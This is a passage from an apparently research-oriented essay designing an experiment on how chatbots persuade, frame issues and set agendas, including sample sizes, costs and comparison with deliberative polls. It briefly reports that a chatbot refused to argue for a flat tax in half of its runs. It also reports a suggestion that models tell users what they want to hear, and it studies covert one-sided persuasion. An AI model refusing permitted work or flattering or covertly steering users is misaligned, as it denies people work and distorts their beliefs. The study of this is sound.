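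Afterwards, the woman rates the runway and ranks the issues again. She also divides 100 points among six considerations by how much each matters to her, rates how good or bad the runway would be for each, and takes a quiz on facts from both sides. Then she divides £1 between herself, a group that campaigns for the runway and a group that campaigns against it.

The money measures behaviour, and measuring attitudes is no substitute for that. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the conditions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other.

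Asking participants whether the chatbot was trying to influence them could act as a warning, so those questions come last, and only a random half of participants get them in the first session. A month later, everyone answers all the questions again and divides another £1.

Testing equivalence framing requires only a small addition. At the end of the first session, the chatbot presents an unrelated choice between two flood-defence plans, described by either the houses saved or the houses lost. People in the no-conversation group read the same choice on a survey page. Comparing the groups would show whether the wording has more influence when it comes from a chatbot than from a survey page, which Pilli and Nallur's experiments couldn't test.

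### What each comparison tests

The four effects need five comparisons, because framing comes in two kinds.

| Effect | Comparison | Main outcome | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence framing | Houses saved or houses lost | Choice of plan | People choose alike under both wordings |
| Emphasis framing | One-sided or balanced | Attitude and weights | Attitudes match, or differ while the weights match |
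| Agenda-setting | Balanced or no conversation | Rank of the issue discussed | The issue ranks no higher |
| Inoculation (warning only) | Disclosed before or one-sided | Attitude | The chatbot persuades both groups equally |
| Sleeper effect | Disclosed after or no conversation | Change in attitude after the first session | Attitudes move no further towards the chatbot's side |

A non-significant difference isn't enough to refute an effect, since a small experiment can produce one even when the effect is real. The researchers have to show that the confidence interval excludes any effect large enough to matter, such as 2 points on the attitude scale.

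For emphasis framing, the researchers also have to separate weights from information. In the expectancy-value model, an attitude is the sum of each consideration's weight (w) times its rating (v). The difference between two groups then splits into two parts:

difference = Σ(difference in w × average v) + Σ(average w × difference in v)

Suppose the balanced group gives jobs a weight of 0.6 and a rating of +3, and noise a weight of 0.4 and a rating of −2, for an attitude of +1.0. The one-sided group gives jobs a weight of 0.45 and a rating of +2, and noise a weight of 0.55 and a rating of −2, for an attitude of −0.2. Of the 1.2-point difference, 0.675 comes from the weights and 0.525 from the lower rating for jobs. On the strict definition, only the 0.675 is framing. This calculation is approximate because it multiplies group averages and relies on self-reported weights.

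A follow-up after a month could miss a real sleeper effect. With the illustrative lifetimes in the decay model, persuasion peaks a week after the conversation and has fallen below its starting level by the fourth week. The researchers should therefore also ask a single attitude question after a week. The test also works only if the notice reduces persuasion at first and people later forget it. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed a chatbot's intent, only 79.1% of participants could recall the disclosure correctly at the end of the same session. Asking again after a month would show how many more had forgotten.

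The notice tests only the warning half of inoculation. Testing the other half would take a sixth group that also reads refutations of two of the chatbot's arguments.

### How many people it takes

The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a 2-point difference and a standard deviation of 25, n is 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4, or 2,450.

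Adjusting for people's first ratings reduces this number. If the first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, the adjustment removes 0.8², or 64%, of the variance, so the experiment needs 36% as many people, about 880 per group. If 30% drop out before the follow-up, it has to start with 880 / 0.7, or about 1,260 per group.

A correlation of 0.8 is probably optimistic. It would leave a standard deviation of 15 points after the adjustment, whereas 19.4 points remained in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data, even though they measured attitudes immediately. Dropout could also be higher. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), an experiment on AI conversations about sustainable shopping, only 287 of 576 people returned after about two months.

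| Assumption | People per group at follow-up | People per group at the start | Total for five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment, 30% drop out | 2,450 | 3,500 | 17,500 |
| Correlation of 0.8, 30% drop out | 880 | 1,260 | 6,300 |
| Spread of 19.4 points, 30% drop out | 1,470 | 2,110 | 10,500 |
| Correlation of 0.8, half drop out | 880 | 1,760 | 8,800 |

With 6,300 people and a spread of 19.4 points, the experiment could still reliably detect a difference of 2.6 points after a month. That is close to the 2.5-point gap that the decay model implies if a warning stops people from accepting the arguments.

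The other tests need fewer people. For equivalence framing, the formula becomes n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/h², so detecting an effect of h = 0.2 requires about 390 people per wording. An experiment with 6,300 people would have 2,520 per wording in the chatbot groups and 630 per wording in the group that reads the survey page. It could detect a difference in h of about 0.18 between the chatbot's framing effect and the page's. For agenda-setting, 1,260 people per group is enough to detect a rise from 20% to about 25% in the share who put the issue they discussed in their top two.

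### What software can check beforehand

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers can send the chatbot a neutral question about each policy 400 times and count how many replies omit each consideration. With 400 replies, the margin of error is at most 5 percentage points. They can also ask open questions, such as what matters most in the next election, and record which issues appear, in what order and at what length.

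Researchers can test for equivalence framing by rewording the same facts, as Zhang and colleagues did, and checking whether the AI's recommendation changes more often than when they repeat identical prompts.

Trial runs also show whether a chatbot will refuse to argue for a position. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot refused to argue for a flat tax in 5 of 10 runs, so they reworded the policy.

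Software can check facts reasonably well. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared a model with two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages. The model's counts of claims correlated with theirs at 0.87, and its accuracy ratings at 0.84. That is good enough to monitor thousands of conversations, but the chatbots should still choose from facts that people have checked in advance.

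Having software grade the quality of a discussion is riskier. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents matched people on measures such as respect and justification, but showed little improvement in how consistently their preferences followed from their reasons. A chatbot's replies could likewise look fair and thoughtful without helping anyone think.

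### Comparing AI with citizens' deliberation

A 6-point drop in support for the runway would show that the one-sided chatbot influenced people, but not that the influence was bad. Every answer frames its subject, including the balanced chatbot's, since somebody chose its 40 facts. Giving both sides equal space can also mislead people when the evidence is lopsided, as it is for most conspiracy theories.

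*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing AI influence with the results of deliberative polls. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s. Randomly sampled citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then give their opinions again. This standard is appealing because people who disagree about a policy might still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind about it.

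*DeliberationBench* used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes, energy, voting and how chatbots should behave. In the study, 4,088 Americans rated some of these proposals from 0 to 10 before and after talking with one of six models. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic, and the rest talked about travel. No model was told to persuade, and the only instruction for the policy conversations was not to reveal the model's name or maker.

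About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. This association was significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The six models had similar effects.

But the gap between Democrats and Republicans was almost unchanged after the AI conversations (+0.03 points), while it shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear, though they didn't test this.

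They also raise several objections to their own standard. Experts still have to choose what goes into the briefings, and the idea of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy. They left out immigration because polls go out of date. A model might also inform people better than a poll did, and penalising the model for the difference would then be wrong. They advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

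Hewitt and colleagues attribute the match to discussing the policy because they found no significant association among people who talked about travel. But that group was only a third as large, so they could have missed a similar association there.

A correlation can also hide a consistent push. Suppose deliberation changes support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1, and a chatbot changes it by +3, +2 and +1. The correlation is perfect, yet the chatbot raised support for a proposal that deliberation made less popular. Reporting the average gap between the two sets of changes, here 2 points, would reveal the push.

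### Judging the process or the outcome

Hewitt and colleagues' benchmark scores a chatbot by where people's opinions end up, although they describe it as procedural. A chatbot that produced the same changes in opinion by lying would therefore pass.

Under a stricter process standard, a chatbot fails if it deceived people or concealed its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite philosophical work that finds covert influence objectionable because its purpose is concealed. An auditor can check for concealment by reading a chatbot's instructions and transcripts, without waiting for harm or deciding whether the runway is a good idea. But a chatbot can still pass by announcing its goal and then reciting 20 true facts against the runway, even if this gives users a one-sided picture. A health service's chatbot that hides its aim of getting smokers to quit fails, even if it saves lives.

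An outcome standard is based on whether people end up worse off, for example with less money or more false beliefs. It can detect a chatbot that misleads with true statements. But it is hard to agree on what counts as worse, because some outcomes, such as opposing a runway, are not clearly bad in the way that losing one's savings is.

The Deliberative Reason Index, which Flechtner uses, is an outcome measure that doesn't need a correct answer. People rate 20 to 40 considerations and rank several policies. For each pair of people, the index compares how similar their ratings are (ρ_C) with how similar their rankings are (ρ_P), both as correlations:

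index = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ_C − ρ_P|

If the correlation between two people's ratings is 0.6 and the correlation between their rankings is 0.2, the index is 1 − 2 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 0.2. If both correlations are 0.6, the index is 1, because the two people agree about policies as much as they agree about reasons. A chatbot that gave everyone the same reasons and the same conclusion would also score 1, so the index can't identify one-sided persuasion.

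The five-group experiment has two measures that would help, and one is the quiz, because people who disagree about the runway can still agree on how many jobs it would create. If the one-sided group knew more about noise than the no-conversation group and as much about jobs, the chatbot informed them selectively. If their job estimates became less accurate, the chatbot misled them with true statements.

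The other is the effect of disclosure after the conversation. If support for the chatbot's position falls when people learn its goal, the drop is a rough estimate of how much of the persuasion depended on concealment, because people might overreact and discard facts they have no reason to doubt. The quiz would also help detect this overreaction.

A process standard is the better basis for a ban because a company can know in advance whether its chatbot complies. Outcome measures are more useful for deciding which chatbots to investigate, including those that disclose everything.

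### Whether anyone could run it

Participants in British experiments of this kind earn about £12 an hour. If the first session takes 30 minutes and the follow-up 15, pay and bonuses would come to about £62,000 for 6,300 people, or about £103,000 for 10,500, excluding recruitment fees. A developer could afford this for a major release but not for every update. Between major releases, it could rerun the software checks and repeat the experiment only if the checks showed a substantial change.

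Existing studies show that people will take part for long enough. Hackenburg and colleagues lost about 31% of participants over 5 to 10 months in their contest between AI and expert humans, which supports the assumed dropout rate of 30%. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people had to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

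*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial of personalisation, is the most relevant model for a test of repeated conversations. Participants asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days, for 15 to 20 minutes at a time. One version of the chatbot had no information about the user, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire. The trial paid $20 an hour, and 999 of the 1,107 people who completed the first session completed all five.

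With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful. Personalisation did not significantly change these trends, but it did affect some other outcomes. After the first session, for example, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised version than from the non-personalised one. The version with summaries had no earlier sessions to draw on during that session, so its different instructions may explain this result.

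Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure matters more than personalisation for many outcomes. But everyone in the trial talked with an AI, so the trends might partly reflect people getting used to the study or answering the same questions every day. Adding a group that has no conversations would separate these explanations from the effect of talking with an AI. To test whether influence builds up, the researchers could randomly assign half of each chatbot group to return for four more conversations, and recruit more participants to make up for the smaller groups.

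The main ethical problem is that the researchers can't explain the study to the one-sided group until the follow-up a month later, because the explanation would be a discounting cue. They can limit the harm by using only true statements and avoiding elections and medical decisions. The consent form should tell participants that the researchers are withholding some details until the end. Everyone, including those who drop out, should then get the full explanation and be able to have their data deleted, as in the personalisation trial. If an ethics board still objected to the delay, the researchers could shorten it to a week, though they would learn nothing about longer-lasting effects.

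Multiple testing is easier to deal with. Six outcomes, measured twice in each of four comparisons between groups, make 48 tests. If the chatbots had no effect, two or three would be significant by chance. The researchers should register one main test in advance for each of the five rows in the table of comparisons, and treat everything else as exploratory. They could also apply the Holm correction, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did. This correction compares the smallest of the five p-values with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on. The study would need about 49% more people to have an 80% chance of passing the strictest threshold than to have the same chance of passing 0.05.

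Narrow samples are harder to fix. Most of these studies recruited British or American adults who take online surveys for money, and some of these participants also get help from AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an AI-text detector on what their participants had written and flagged 6.1% of them, which matters for a quiz that a chatbot could answer. Studies elsewhere are feasible. *Talk2AI* (2026) followed 770 Italians, selected to represent the country's adults, through four weekly conversations with one of four models. A study in a second country would need only three of the five groups (no-conversation, balanced and one-sided) to check whether framing and agenda-setting work the same way there. That would take about 3,800 people instead of 6,300.
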